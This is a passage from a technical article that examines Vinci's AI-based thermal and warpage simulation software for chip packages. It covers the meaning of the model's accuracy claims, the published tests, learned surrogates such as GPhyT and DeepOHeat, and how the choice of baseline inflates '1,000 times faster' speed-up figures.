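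None of the five criteria requires a learned model. A finite element program that prepared its own geometry and ran in minutes would meet them all. Customers may not mind, since they are paying for results, but one cannot tell from the criteria whether Vinci has a foundation model in the sense researchers use.

### The General Physics Transformer

The General Physics Transformer (GPhyT), built by Wiesner and colleagues, is much closer to the research meaning of "foundation model". It uses the type of neural network behind language models, which can use information from every other piece of the input when processing each piece. The largest version has 385 million weights.

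The model was trained on 1.8 terabytes of data, or more than 2.4 million snapshots, from seven sets of two-dimensional simulations. They include fluid layers sliding past each other, shock waves, flow past obstacles, convection between a hot and a cold plate, gas heating up or cooling down in a channel, and water pushing air out of a porous material. Three sets came from The Well, a public collection. The team produced the other four, some with COMSOL's commercial software, so the model learned physics from the output of conventional solvers.

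The input is four successive snapshots of a system. Each has 256 by 128 pixels and five values per pixel: pressure, density, temperature and the two components of velocity. The software also computes how each value changes between neighbouring pixels and from one snapshot to the next, and supplies those differences as extra input. The network outputs the rate of change of every value. A standard numerical step then gives the next snapshot:

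next snapshot = current snapshot + rate of change × time step

To predict further ahead, the software feeds each result back in as input.

GPhyT is not given equations, viscosities or conductivities. It has to infer them from the snapshots, much as a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. The team encouraged this by varying the time between snapshots and rescaling each dataset separately, so the network could not simply memorise the usual speeds and sizes. Accuracy improved most when the input went from one snapshot to two, which makes sense because a single snapshot contains little information about how fast the flow is changing.

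On new simulations of familiar systems, GPhyT's typical error in predicting the next snapshot was about a seventh of the next best model's. The team then tested it on systems missing from the training data. Some had familiar physics with new boundary conditions, and two were entirely new: a supersonic shock wave hitting an obstacle, and a turbulent layer where hot and cold gas mix and lose heat by radiation. GPhyT's errors on these two were considerably higher from the first step, though still lower than the rival models'.

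Wiesner and colleagues measure error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting the image's average value everywhere. Over 24 steps on the unseen systems, GPhyT was the only model that stayed below 1. This is a real result for a model with no retraining, but it is far from engineering accuracy. The scale uses squared errors, so even a score of 0.5 would mean a typical error of about 70% of the variation in the field. The team reports medians because every model occasionally makes a severe mistake that would dominate an average, but those mistakes matter most to an engineer who has to sign off a chip. They write that no model they tested could replace a numerical solver, and that practical use will require improvements of "orders of magnitude" in accuracy and stability.

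There is a practical catch as well. For a new problem, someone has to run a numerical solver to produce the four opening snapshots.

GPhyT is poor evidence for or against Vinci's product. It handles 163,840 values per snapshot, while Vinci reports designs with more than 15 billion unknowns, about 90,000 times as many. Doubling the number of input pieces roughly quadruples the computation GPhyT needs to compare them, so scaling it to a full chip package would require substantial changes. The problems also differ, because a steady heat calculation has no earlier snapshots from which to infer the physics. The engineer already knows the equation and supplies the conductivities, and the difficulty is the size and detail of the geometry.

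### Three ways to combine a learned model with a solver

A company that wants both speed and reliability can use a learned model at different points in the calculation, and where it uses the model determines what error guarantees are possible.

**The prediction is the answer.** Using the prediction directly is the fastest option, but the only assurance of its accuracy is statistical. If the model was within one degree on 99% of test designs, it will probably do about as well on another design of the same kind, but there is no such assurance for an unfamiliar kind. The software can still insert the predicted temperatures into the discretised equations and compute the residual. A large residual is a warning that the prediction is wrong, but computing it does not improve the prediction.

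**The prediction is a starting point, and a solver corrects it.** Here the solver keeps iterating until the residual is below a chosen tolerance. For the linear system Ax = b, the remaining error follows exactly from the residual:

error = A⁻¹ × (b − Ax)

In the earlier example of three points in a row, an imbalance of 1 watt at the first point means T₁ is off by 2 degrees and T₂ by 1. An imbalance of a hundredth of a watt makes those errors a hundredth as large. In a real package the error per watt can be far larger, so engineers set strict tolerances. Once the solver has met the tolerance, this bound on the error holds however bad the prediction was, though a bad prediction makes the solver take longer.

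A good first guess reduces the solver's work only modestly. In the same example, the solver took ten rounds to bring T₁ within 0.02 degrees of its true value when it started from 40°C everywhere. Suppose a learned model supplies 49.5°C for T₂, whose true value is 50°C. That guess is twenty times closer than 40°C, but the solver still needs six rounds because each round only halves the error. A learned model can help more as a preconditioner, which proposes a correction in every round. The solver computes the residual, the model estimates the temperature change that would remove it, and the solver applies that change and checks again. With perfect corrections, one round would be enough. Multigrid methods already do this job well without learning, so a learned preconditioner has strong competition.

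**The model only prepares the geometry and the mesh.** The solver computes all of the physics, so the result has the same assurances and weaknesses as any other finite element calculation. For example, if the model deletes a detail that carried heat away from a hotspot, checking the residual and mesh convergence will not reveal the mistake, because both checks apply to the simplified design.

### A published example of prediction with correction

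DeepOHeat-v1, which Yu, Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a heat model for three-dimensional chips that pairs a neural operator with an iterative solver. Its operator is of the DeepONet type. One network reads the settings of the problem, such as the map of where the chip uses power, and outputs a list of coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on. Another reads a position x and outputs the values of a matching list of shapes there. The predicted temperature is

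T(x) = b₁t₁(x) + b₂t₂(x) + …

The team trained it by penalising violations of the heat equation, as in a PINN. The new version's network for the shapes is more flexible than the one in the original DeepOHeat of 2023, and this reduced the error by a factor of 1.25 in one test case and 6.29 in another. The new version also splits each shape into separate factors for length, width and height, so on a grid with 100 points along each axis, the networks process 300 coordinates instead of a million points. In the team's baseline case, this split made training 62 times faster and reduced memory use by a factor of 31.

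The more important addition is a check on the predictions. A confidence score indicates how far to trust each one, and the software can refine a prediction by passing it to GMRES, a standard iterative method that improves it on a conventional grid. The team used the model to find the placement of heat-producing components that minimizes peak temperature, a search that requires many simulations. The search ran 70.6 times faster than one that used only the conventional solver, with comparable accuracy.

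The original DeepOHeat paper reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 300,000 times over a commercial program for predictions alone, without checking or correction. The tasks and baselines differ, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but one would expect a larger speed-up without those steps because they take up much of the time that prediction saves. DeepOHeat-v1 is also a surrogate by the definition above. It is trained on different settings for a given kind of chip stack, and Yu and colleagues don't present it as a model for every design an engineer might load.

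### What Vinci has disclosed about its system

Vinci's descriptions of its own method have shifted over the past year, and they do not all point to the same arrangement.

| Date | Description |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Vinci launches an "agentic system" that combines "proven physics methods with an AI model", "without meshing" and with "guaranteed accuracy" |
| February 2026 | Vinci advertises "completely automated meshing" and "first-principles convergence", with solver-grade methods as "external verification" |
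| April 2026 | Kabaria tells Nenni that physics AI applies "machine learning and advanced numerical methods" |
| June 2026 | Kabaria tells Chowdhry that engineers get results "without specialist queues or meshing", and later in the interview "without manual meshing" |
| October 2026 | Panneerselvam describes a foundation model combined with a GPU-native physics kernel, according to Gayton |

Kabaria used both versions of the meshing claim in one interview, so the claim did not simply become more accurate over time. Electronics For You's *A Startup Building An AI Copilot For Physics* lists automated meshing on graphics processors among the company's key innovations.

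That profile also attributes the speed to the meshing and to "AI inference engines, GPU-accelerated solvers, and workflow automation", and reports that the platform gives users residual norms and confidence metrics. A residual norm is a single number for the size of the residual. Software has to set up the discretised equations to compute one, so Vinci's system must do more than output plausible temperatures. Reporting a residual norm does not prove that a solver then reduces the residual to a fixed tolerance, because software can also compute a residual for an uncorrected prediction.

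The interpretation that best fits is that a trained model predicts the answer and Vinci's own solver corrects it. This would explain the references to solvers, residuals and "convergence", which normally means that an iteration is settling on an answer. It would also partly justify the claim of "guaranteed accuracy", which a prediction alone could not support. The "GPU-native physics kernel" would then be the code that carries out the iteration, since a kernel here is a routine that runs on a graphics processor.

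The phrase "external verification" in the February release suggests instead that the prediction itself may be the answer, with a solver-grade method used only to check it afterwards. The remaining possibility is that AI prepares the design and a fast but conventional solver does all the physics. This is harder to rule out than Vinci's marketing suggests. Kabaria told Chowdhry that Vinci is not building "a workflow layer on top of legacy simulation", but it could still be building one on top of a new solver of its own. He also insists that the model outputs physical fields, which would rule this possibility out if he was describing the product as it runs today.

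In a customer project Kabaria describes, a large semiconductor company used Vinci to study a package with two silicon dies joined by hybrid bonding. The workflow included "hundreds of finite element simulations for material characterization" as well as a simulation of the full package, and each configuration took about 30 minutes. In its February release, Vinci similarly promises to "derive effective material behavior directly from real geometry". Effective properties are averages, so Vinci seems to be simulating small pieces in detail and using the results as material data for the whole. This is a careful form of homogenisation, similar to what Bloomfield and colleagues did for their wiring layer. It may well be good engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's white paper, which Semiconductor Engineering presents as a case for explicit geometry throughout. Vinci probably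 objects to crude averaging, since it specifically rejects "rule-of-mixtures" formulas in its warpage release.

Accounts of the training data are just as vague. Gayton reports that Vinci uses its own data. Hof (2026), in *Vinci4D's physics model transforms chip design*, reports that it trains on physics equations rather than customer data. Albertson quotes Kabaria as saying that the company took the equations "and trained an AI model ourselves". Gayton's and Hof's reports can both be true, since Vinci could generate artificial designs and solve them with a conventional program, penalise violations of the equations directly, or do some of each. Electronics For You mentions that the company works with Maziar Raissi, a co-creator of PINNs. His involvement makes it more likely that the training uses the equations in some way.

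The source of the training examples matters because they are expensive to produce. NVIDIA notes that simulated training data are often the limiting cost in models of fluid flow. Some researchers are looking for cheaper substitutes. GeoPT, a model trained with synthetic dynamics data, produced simulations with over 100 million mesh points in seconds, according to MIT News. Other companies at least publish the size of their training sets. PhysicsX's aerodynamics model was trained on more than 25 million shapes and associated simulations, according to Digital Engineering's *Siemens and PhysicsX Collaborate to Build Deep Physics Simulation*. Vinci has given no comparable figure in its press releases and interviews.

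Vinci argues that it can do without customer data because physics is universal. The heat equation is indeed the same inside Apple's firewall as outside, as the podcast write-up says, but a learned model is an approximation that works best near its training examples, and the designs inside the firewall differ from those outside. If a solver corrects every prediction, an unusual design will only take longer to run, but without that correction it is the kind of design most likely to get a wrong answer.

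Vinci also hasn't said in those releases and interviews what type of neural network it uses, how many weights it has, whether the same weights handle heat, bending and convection, or how small the residual must be before the software returns a result. Even without these details, customers could answer the most important question, whether a solver does the final work or the result is a prediction, from a log of the residual during one run. A long series of falling values would mean a solver is doing the final work, while a single value at the end would mean the result is a prediction.

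## What "solver-accurate" means and what the tests show

Vinci's October announcement promises "deterministic, solver-accurate physics", in the wording that Simplify reproduces. "Solver-accurate" is Vinci's own term and has no standard definition. The company uses it for results that agree with those of a conventional solver that engineers already trust. An engineer who wants to rely on a computed temperature has to keep four properties apart:

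- Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output.
- Verification means checking that the program has solved its equations correctly.
- Agreement means that two programs give nearly the same result for the same problem.
- Validation means checking the result against a measurement on real hardware.

A result can be repeatable, correctly solved and identical to another program's, and still be far from the temperature of the finished chip.

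### Repeatable but wrong

Suppose a deterministic program computes every peak temperature 10°C too low. On every run, it gives 91°C for a chip that will actually reach 101°C. If the chip's limit is 95°C, the design passes when it should fail.

Such a program could still help an engineer pick the cooler of two layouts, because it is wrong by the same amount for every design and so ranks them correctly. Real errors are rarely that uniform. Suppose two layouts actually peak at 101°C and 96°C, and the program is 10 degrees too low for the first and 2 degrees too low for the second. It will return 91°C and 94°C, and the engineer will pick the hotter layout.

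Kabaria argues in a podcast interview, summarised by Lopez Research, that hardware design needs determinism, meaning the same answer every time, regardless of who asks. A vendor can guarantee this only for a fixed version of the software, because changing the model's weights can change the answer for the same design.

### Solving the equations correctly

The simplest way to verify a program is to give it a problem with a known exact answer. Take a silicon bar 10 millimetres long that produces 0.112 watts in every cubic millimetre. Both ends stay at 40°C and no heat escapes through the sides. For this case the heat equation gives

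temperature rise in the middle = q × length² ÷ (8k)

which is 10 degrees, so the program should return 50°C. With a mesh of only three simple elements, a correct program returns 48.9°C, because the temperature within each element can only follow a straight line. A finer mesh removes that error. If the program still returns 48.9°C with a hundred elements, it has a bug.

No such formula exists for a real package. There the engineer has to rely on the residual and on mesh convergence.

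Kabaria said in a podcast episode recorded before Vinci's commercial release (*Reinventing Semiconductor Packaging*, Advantest Talks Semi) that the AI model produces a guess, which a "physics-driven post-processing tool" then automatically checks and corrects if necessary. This supports the interpretation that a solver finishes the work, or at least did at the time. He expected about 80% of answers to come back much faster than the other 20%, presumably because some guesses need more correction.

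Kabaria calls this "guaranteed accuracy". He acknowledged that the model on its own hallucinates, as language models do, but said the correction keeps those errors from the user. However, this kind of check can only guarantee that the temperatures satisfy the equations for the given mesh, materials and cooling. It is a form of verification, and its value depends on how small an imbalance the tool accepts, which he did not specify.

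### Two solvers can share a mistake

IBM's measurements of solder bumps, described earlier, show how two programs could realistically agree on a wrong answer. Suppose an engineer models a stack of four chips joined by three layers of bumps, with the bumps 50 microns apart, and gives each layer the conductivity from the area-weighted formula. At 1 watt per square millimetre, any correct solver will compute a temperature drop of 2.2 degrees across each layer, or 6.6 degrees in total. Two solvers from rival companies might agree on this to within a hundredth of a degree.

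In IBM's stack, each layer of this kind caused a drop of 8.0 degrees, so three would cause a drop of 24. Both solvers' results are therefore about 17 degrees too low. The error is in the material data that both solvers received, not in the solvers, so comparing them more carefully would not reveal it.

Two solvers can also make the same error if both use a coarse mesh. In the earlier convergence test example, the first mesh gave a peak of 92°C, while the true value for the model was about 97.3°C. A second program on an equally coarse mesh might also return 92°C. A more accurate program would return 97°C, and someone who treated 92°C as the truth would record a five-degree error.

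Kabaria said on the Advantest podcast that the training set for Vinci's AI model contained hundreds of thousands of simulations. For each one, Vinci made up the geometry, materials, boundary conditions and power map, then solved the equation to get the temperature field. This training rewards the model for agreeing with the solver that produced the examples, even where that solver's mesh was too coarse to be accurate. Later agreement with a similar solver is therefore less surprising than it looks, though it does show that the model learned what it was trained to do.

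### Measuring the real thing

Validation requires building the hardware and measuring it. To measure temperature, engineers can read sensors inside the chip or photograph its exposed surface with an infrared camera. To measure warpage, they can optically map the height of the package's surface while heating it. None of this is possible when a chip exists only as a layout file, which is when Vinci's software is meant to be most useful. In practice, engineers validate a method on an earlier product and argue that the next one is similar enough.

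A match with a measurement can also mislead. Engineers often don't know the thermal resistance between a chip and its lid, so they adjust it until the model reproduces the sensor readings. Agreement after that adjustment mainly shows that the model is flexible enough to fit those readings. A stronger test is to keep the adjusted value fixed, change the power pattern and see whether the model predicts the new readings. The sensors also have errors, and a handful of them may all miss the hottest spot.

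Vinci doesn't follow these distinctions closely. The "solver-grounded validation" in its sponsored Semiconductor Engineering article mainly tests agreement, since it requires no measurements. Vinci also advertised "thousands of verified simulations" when it launched. "Verified" is fair if the software checks the residual of each one, but it doesn't mean that anyone has measured a chip.

### What an average error can hide

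Percentages need particular care in thermal work. Suppose we compare a program's temperature predictions with a trusted reference at 1,000 points in a chip, with surroundings at 40°C. At 960 points, the reference temperature is 70°C and the program is off by 0.3 degrees. The other 40 points form a hotspot, where the reference temperature is 100°C and the program is 15 degrees too low.

As a share of the temperature rise, the error is 1% at each cool point and 25% at each hot one. The average is

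(960 × 1% + 40 × 25%) ÷ 1,000 = 1.96%

The program's average error is "under 2%", but it puts the hottest part of the chip at 85°C instead of 100°C. Local errors affect the average even less when it covers the whole package. A hotspot of one square millimetre takes up less than 0.03% of the area of a package 60 millimetres wide, so even a large error there barely changes the average.

A "2% error" is also ambiguous unless the baseline is given, because it can legitimately be computed in different ways. For that 100°C hotspot, it is 1.2 degrees if based on the rise above the surroundings, 2 degrees if based on the Celsius reading, and about 7.5 degrees if based on the absolute temperature (373 kelvins).

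Designers care most about the peak temperature. Siemens, which sells simulation software, warns that modest changes to an AI chip's package can move the hotspot or raise the peak by ten degrees or more. It adds that heat from neighbouring dies can make a die overheat even when every die meets its limit on its own. A useful accuracy test therefore gives the error in each die's peak temperature, in degrees, with both the average and the worst error across all the designs tested.

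### The tests so far

Public accounts describe several tests of Vinci's software but give an error figure for only one. That figure appears in YesPress' *Hardik Kabaria*, a profile of the chief executive. The table shows what each account discloses about accuracy.

| Test | Who ran it | What the software simulated | Compared with | Accuracy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 conference paper, described by Advantest Talks Semi | Vinci's founders and co-authors | Wiring layers and silicon interposers | Not specified | No figure |
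| "EPTC 2025 study", cited by YesPress | Not specified | Not specified | Conventional FEA | Deviation under 2%, error measure not specified |
| High-bandwidth-memory study, summarised by Semiconductor Engineering | Vinci | Processor and memory stacks on a silicon interposer | Not specified | No figure |
| Warpage benchmark, published by Vinci | Vinci | Large circuit boards and packages | Not specified | No figure |
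| Stacked-die study, described by Chowdhry | Vinci and a large chip company | Two dies joined by hybrid bonding | Not specified | No figure |
| Customer benchmarks, reported by Vinci | More than ten chip companies | Not specified | The companies' FEA solvers and experimental data | "Matching or exceeding" established methods |

### The figure of under 2%

According to YesPress, a peer-reviewed study at the 2025 Electronics Packaging Technology Conference (EPTC) found less than 2% deviation from finite element analysis at 240 times the speed. YesPress does not give the study's title or authors, or say whether the 2% is an average, a maximum or the error at the hottest point.

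A paper by Vinci's founders did appear at the conference one year earlier. The IEEE (2024) table of contents for the December 2024 meeting in Singapore lists *Towards AI-Assisted Design of Thermal Management Strategies*. Its ten authors include Kabaria and Osentoski, with Gamal Refai-Ahmed listed first. YesPress may have the year wrong, or a second paper may have followed in 2025. The profile is careless about this period in any case, claiming that Vinci made no conference appearances in its two years of stealth although the founders' paper was in the 2024 proceedings. It also advertises "zero approximation", which no numerical method can offer.

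On the Advantest podcast, Kabaria discussed the 2024 paper, which covered examples such as silicon interposers and redistribution layers, the thin copper wiring that reroutes connections within a package. He said the AI models solved these hundreds of times faster, which would fit the figure of 240 and is slight evidence that YesPress is referring to the same work.

If so, the 2% comes from tests on parts of a package, and its meaning depends on what the researchers computed. Kabaria said the software can tell a layout engineer the thermal conductivity of a design. A 2% error in one layer's conductivity would be excellent, since it would change the 8-degree drop across a layer of bumps in IBM's stack by only about 0.16 degrees. A 2% average error over a temperature field is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since it could hide a hotspot error like the one calculated above.

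The 2024 paper may also have tested a system that Vinci was about to redesign. Kabaria dates a key part of the present architecture to a flight back from Singapore in late 2024, probably after the December conference there where the founders had the paper. The newer system may well be more accurate, but the paper isn't evidence of that. Peer review makes gross mistakes in a conference paper less likely, but reviewers seldom run the software themselves.

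### The high-bandwidth-memory package

The white paper on high-bandwidth memory is closer to what Vinci sells. It applies the software to a "representative" 2.5D package, the usual side-by-side arrangement of processor and memory. Vinci's model individually represents the metal wiring layers, the solder bumps and the through-silicon vias (copper-filled holes that carry signals down through a die).

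This is a sensible test because heat from the processor warms the memory next to it, and a single average temperature for a tall memory stack can conceal one die that is too hot. The paper's title describes its analysis of both heat and warpage as "solver-accurate". Semiconductor Engineering's summary explains why the problem is hard and what Vinci set out to do, but it doesn't name a reference solver or measurement, or give an error in degrees or microns.

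The summary also describes packages with hundreds of billions of degrees of freedom and calls conventional finite element analysis impractical at that scale. If that is right, nobody has a full-resolution conventional result to compare with Vinci's. The claim that Vinci is solver-accurate can then be tested directly only on smaller or simpler problems, and its accuracy at full scale has to be inferred from those tests.

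Such an argument can be a good one. An engineer could compare Vinci's software with a conventional solver on a region small enough for the conventional solver to resolve completely. Huang and colleagues showed that this is feasible by resolving every bump in a stack one millimetre wide in half an hour. The engineer could then check the whole package by refining Vinci's mesh and confirming that all the heat that enters also leaves. Together these checks would be fairly convincing evidence that the software had solved its equations. Comparing it with a coarse model of the whole package would be less useful, because neither agreement nor disagreement would show which program was right about the fine detail.

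It would also matter how much of the package Vinci resolves directly. In *Vinci's physics-informed model*, an engineering forum discussion, one participant had read a Vinci paper on thermal analysis of semiconductor packages, possibly the same one. They thought the method was a multiscale analysis, in which small-scale calculations supply averaged properties for a larger model. They were unsure what the AI contributed, but guessed that a learned model might replace part of the averaging. Another participant tried to download the paper and found that the site asked for personal information first.

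This is one reader's impression, but it fits the customer project in which Vinci ran hundreds of small simulations to characterise materials. If the method works this way, a fair test has to include the averaging, so the conventional solver has to start from the original layout, or at least from its own averages. If Vinci gave its own averaged conductivities to both programs, they would agree on the temperature of the package even if the averages were badly wrong, just as two solvers agree on IBM's bumps.

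### Warpage and stacked dies

There is even less published evidence on warpage. The benchmark that Vinci published in February 2026 included circuit boards and packages 100 millimetres wide with features smaller than a micron. The release refers to "stable, repeatable results", but it gives no computed or measured warpage for any of these objects, nor the difference between two solvers' results. The benchmark therefore supports a claim about scale and determinism, although Vinci presents it as a demonstration of "solver-grade accuracy".

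Good results on heat would not show that Vinci predicts warpage accurately either. Kabaria said on the Advantest podcast that Vinci builds one foundation model per physical phenomenon and would train a different one for warpage. Vinci now advertises a single pretrained model, so this may have changed. Even so, predicting warpage requires different material data from predicting heat. The moulding plastic around the chips typically expands several times as much per degree once it is warm enough to soften, so two solvers that both use its room-temperature expansion rate will agree with each other but predict the wrong shape.

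The stacked-die study that Kabaria described to Chowdhry was instead meant to compare many variants of one package. The software mainly has to get the differences between configurations right, which it can do even if every temperature is a few degrees off. Kabaria did not give an error figure or say whether a conventional solver ranked the configurations in the same order. Running perhaps ten of them through a conventional solver, including the best and the worst, would have checked the ranking with modest effort.

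### Benchmarks that chip companies keep private

Vinci's broadest accuracy claim is that more than ten semiconductor companies have independently compared its results with their own solvers and experimental data. Vinci says its software matched or exceeded the accuracy of established methods "in every case". SiliconANGLE reported a very similar claim in December 2025, before Vinci launched its warpage product, so many of the comparisons were probably about heat.

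These benchmarks could be the best evidence available, because chip companies test on the designs they care about and lose a great deal of money if a package overheats. Some have measurements from earlier products, and Electronics For You reports that customers can use their own experimental data to validate Vinci's predictions. A company that has seen the comparison on its own designs may have good reason to trust the software.

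Outsiders learn much less, because Vinci does not disclose how many designs each company tested, what difference counted as a match, or how many of the comparisons involved measurements. If the customer's solver is the standard, Vinci can at best match it. "Exceeding the accuracy" of that solver would require comparing both with something more accurate, such as a measurement or a much finer mesh. Vinci could have done this in some of the tests, since it mentions experimental data, but it has not published an example.

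"Independently" may also be too strong. Kabaria told Nenni that in most engagements "we" run Vinci on the customer's real designs, then compare the output with baselines the customer already trusts. This is a reasonable way to introduce a new tool, and the customer still controls the baseline. But a vendor's engineers can correct a bad set-up before it affects the results, and a customer who later uses the tool alone won't have that help.

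The number of designs makes a large difference to what a perfect record shows. Suppose the software fails on an unknown fraction p of designs, and n designs chosen at random all pass. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If ten companies tested one design each, p could be as high as 26%. If they tested ten each, the limit falls to about 3%. Vinci could accurately say "in every case" in both situations. The calculation also assumes that Vinci counts every company that ran a benchmark, including any that were dissatisfied and stopped.

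A company could publish better evidence without revealing any chip layouts. For example, it could list the error in peak temperature for each of fifty unnamed designs, along with the design's power and package type. Readers could then see the typical error, the worst error, and whether errors grow for denser designs.

### What an engineer needs before sign-off

At sign-off, engineers approve a design for manufacture, after which a mistake becomes very expensive. Kabaria himself said on the Advantest podcast that customers should run "tens of examples", not just one, before they rely on the software. Lopez Research similarly says that "trust but verify" in high-stakes design work includes building benchmarks before deployment.

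By the formula above, thirty designs without a failure would limit the plausible failure rate to about 10%. That is low enough for choosing among early layouts but hardly low enough to skip a final check. The thirty designs should include awkward ones, since Kabaria expects that some customer will always invent a geometry unlike anything in the training data. The company also has to repeat the benchmark when Vinci updates the model. Kabaria said Vinci uses logs from customers' runs, though not their designs, to find where the model did badly and make it more general.

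For the particular design, the engineer needs the residual and the tolerance, a result on at least one finer mesh, and a heat balance. If 500 watts enter the package and only 480 watts flow out in the simulation, something is wrong, even if the temperature map looks plausible. The engineer also needs to know where the conductivities came from and, preferably, to have measurements from a similar package that were not used to adjust the model.

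All of this then has to fit within the margin. Suppose the software computes a peak of 91°C for a chip with a limit of 95°C. Refining the mesh suggests an error of up to 0.5 degrees, and earlier benchmarks show differences of up to 1.5 degrees from a trusted solver at the hotspot. The thermal resistance of the bumps and the performance of the heat sink are uncertain enough to add another 5 degrees. If these errors are independent, engineers usually combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

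√(0.5² + 1.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.2 degrees

The peak could then be about 96°C, so the engineer can't approve the design. Even perfect agreement with the trusted solver and a perfect mesh would only reduce the uncertainty to 5 degrees, and the design would still fail by a degree. Before approving it, the engineer would have to measure the bumps and the heat sink more precisely, improve the cooling or reduce the power.

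## What "1,000 times faster" means

Vinci advertises simulations "up to 1,000x faster than traditional tools", so 1,000 is the best case. A speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, so it means little without the old time, or baseline. In its February 2026 release, Vinci doesn't name the traditional tool, the machine it ran on or the design it simulated. BeyondMath, a London company with its own physics model, also promises results up to 1,000 times faster, but its baseline is "traditional supercomputing methods".

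### How the baseline changes the ratio

Suppose a conventional program takes 10 hours to solve a thermal model on an ordinary processor (CPU), and a new program solves it in 36 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The new program is 1,000 times faster, but some of that speedup comes from the GPU. If the conventional program takes one hour on the same GPU, the new program is only 100 times faster.

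The two results may also differ in accuracy. Suppose the conventional temperature is within 0.1 degrees of the model's true value and the new one is within 0.4. The conventional program can match the 0.4-degree accuracy with elements twice as large in each direction, so it needs only an eighth as many. It then finishes in about seven and a half minutes, and the speed ratio is 12.5.

Counting set-up time changes the speedup again. If an engineer spends 48 hours preparing the conventional model and the new program prepares its own in one hour, the whole job drops from 58 hours to about one, a factor of 57. Moving the conventional solver to the GPU and coarsening its mesh would only lower that factor to about 48, because preparation takes nearly all of the time. A vendor could honestly advertise this program as 1,000, 100, 57, 48 or 12.5 times faster.

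A vendor can also require both programs to resolve every solder bump. That is fair if the engineer needs that detail, but it inflates the speedup if an averaged model would be enough. In *Therm-FM*'s small chip stack, averaging alone made a conventional solver almost 300 times faster and hardly changed the temperatures.

### Weak baselines in machine-learning research

Researchers have often made this kind of mistake. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard numerical method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They checked whether each of the 76 compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was efficient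 for that equation. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one of these tests, and the 14 that passed both tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times. Compared with a conventional solver of similar accuracy, the neural network was 7 times faster, even though it ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a laptop's CPU.

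The survey left out solid mechanics, so its results don't apply to warpage. It included Poisson's equation, which is the steady heat equation for a material with uniform conductivity, and two of the ten repeats used it, both on two-dimensional squares. In one, a 12-fold speed-up became a slowdown of 35 to 500 times. In the other, a two- to threefold speed-up became a slowdown of about 1,000 times. A direct solver is very hard to beat on problems like these, but it would run out of memory on a three-dimensional package with billions of unknowns, so one can't apply these numbers to Vinci.

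More recently, Yang and Wang (2026) found the same problem in structural and thermal design. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, they tested released code for eight learned methods on one workstation. Topology optimisation determines where to put material so that a part is stiff or conducts heat well. For one design generator, the published timings implied a 134-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 79-fold when both original programs ran on the workstation, and 19-fold after Yang and Wang gave the conventional method an efficient GPU solver. When they counted only the time the conventional method needed to match the generator's design, the speed-up was 3.5-fold.

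Yang and Wang's most relevant case for chip packages is a neural network that estimates a material's thermal conductivity, since Vinci also has to derive averaged properties from fine structure. The original article's timings implied speed-ups of 2,280 to 24,747 times, but the network was only 3.6 times faster than a direct solver that was at least as accurate. One generator, however, was still more than 16,000 times faster than its article's own conventional code, which ran over 4,600 finite element analyses for each design. Yang and Wang didn't test whether a better conventional algorithm would close that gap.

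### The cost of training

A speed-up per run also leaves out the computing time needed to create the model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, examined the showcase application in the original Fourier neural operator paper. The network was 440 times faster per prediction, but only about 1.5 times faster end to end. In their own tests on a standard problem, a network with errors below 1% had to make more than 30,000 predictions before it saved computing time overall.

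McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for this break-even point, which rearranges to

number of runs = (data cost + training cost) ÷ [conventional time per run × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)]

Vinci is better placed than most developers to make up for the compute used in training, because it ships one model to every customer and all their runs contribute to the savings. If each of its hundreds of thousands of training simulations had taken as much compute as a customer's conventional run, customers would together need at least that many runs to save as much compute as training used. The training examples were probably much smaller than full packages, so the real number is likely far lower. Customers mostly care about the price of the software.

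Vinci's combination of speed and generality is unusual by research standards. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, argue that foundation models in this field have grown too large to compete with conventional solvers on speed. Their own design aims only to match those solvers. If Vinci's model handles new designs without retraining and is hundreds of times faster than a good solver, it has done something this line of research has not.

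### Conventional solvers on GPUs

Meanwhile, the conventional programs are getting faster. In November 2025, COMSOL added support for a direct solver that runs on NVIDIA's GPUs, and it names the hardware on both sides of its comparisons:

| Simulation | GPU | CPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a wheel rim | One RTX 5000 Ada | Intel W5-2465X | 2 |
| Sound through a perforated plate | Four H100s | Two Intel Xeon Platinum 8260s | Nearly 5 |
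| Miniature earphone speaker | One H100 | Intel Core i9-10920X | 8 |

The largest gain comes from comparing a data-centre GPU with a desktop chip from 2019, so some of it is due to newer and more expensive hardware. Iterative solvers can gain more. In four of Yang and Wang's test cases, an efficient GPU solver made the conventional method 4.2 to 20 times faster without changing the optimisation algorithm.

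Numerical precision also affects these comparisons. Storing each number in 4 bytes instead of the usual 8 halves the memory needed and, according to COMSOL, often roughly doubles the speed. Whether the result is still accurate enough depends on the model, and users may have to test it. A fair comparison would therefore state the precision used on both sides.

### Vinci's figures side by side

Vinci promised results in "seconds instead of days" at its launch in December 2025, D2P Magazine reported. Other figures for its software, some from before the launch, measure different things.

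| Source | Old and new | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vinci, February 2026 | "Traditional tools" against Vinci | Up to 1,000 |
| Nenni, April 2026 | Simulations completed in the same engineering time | Often up to 1,000 times as many |
| YesPress, citing the EPTC study | Finite element analysis against Vinci | 240 |
| Advantest Talks Semi, before commercial release | Conventional solvers against Vinci | "Hundreds" for 80% of runs, 30 for the rest |
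| Chowdhry, June 2026 | "Days" against 30 minutes | 96 for two days, 240 for five |
| Albertson, October 2026 | Two weeks against one day after a design change | 14 |

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, explains how 1,000 and 14 could both be right. It gives the speed-up of a whole job when only one step gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

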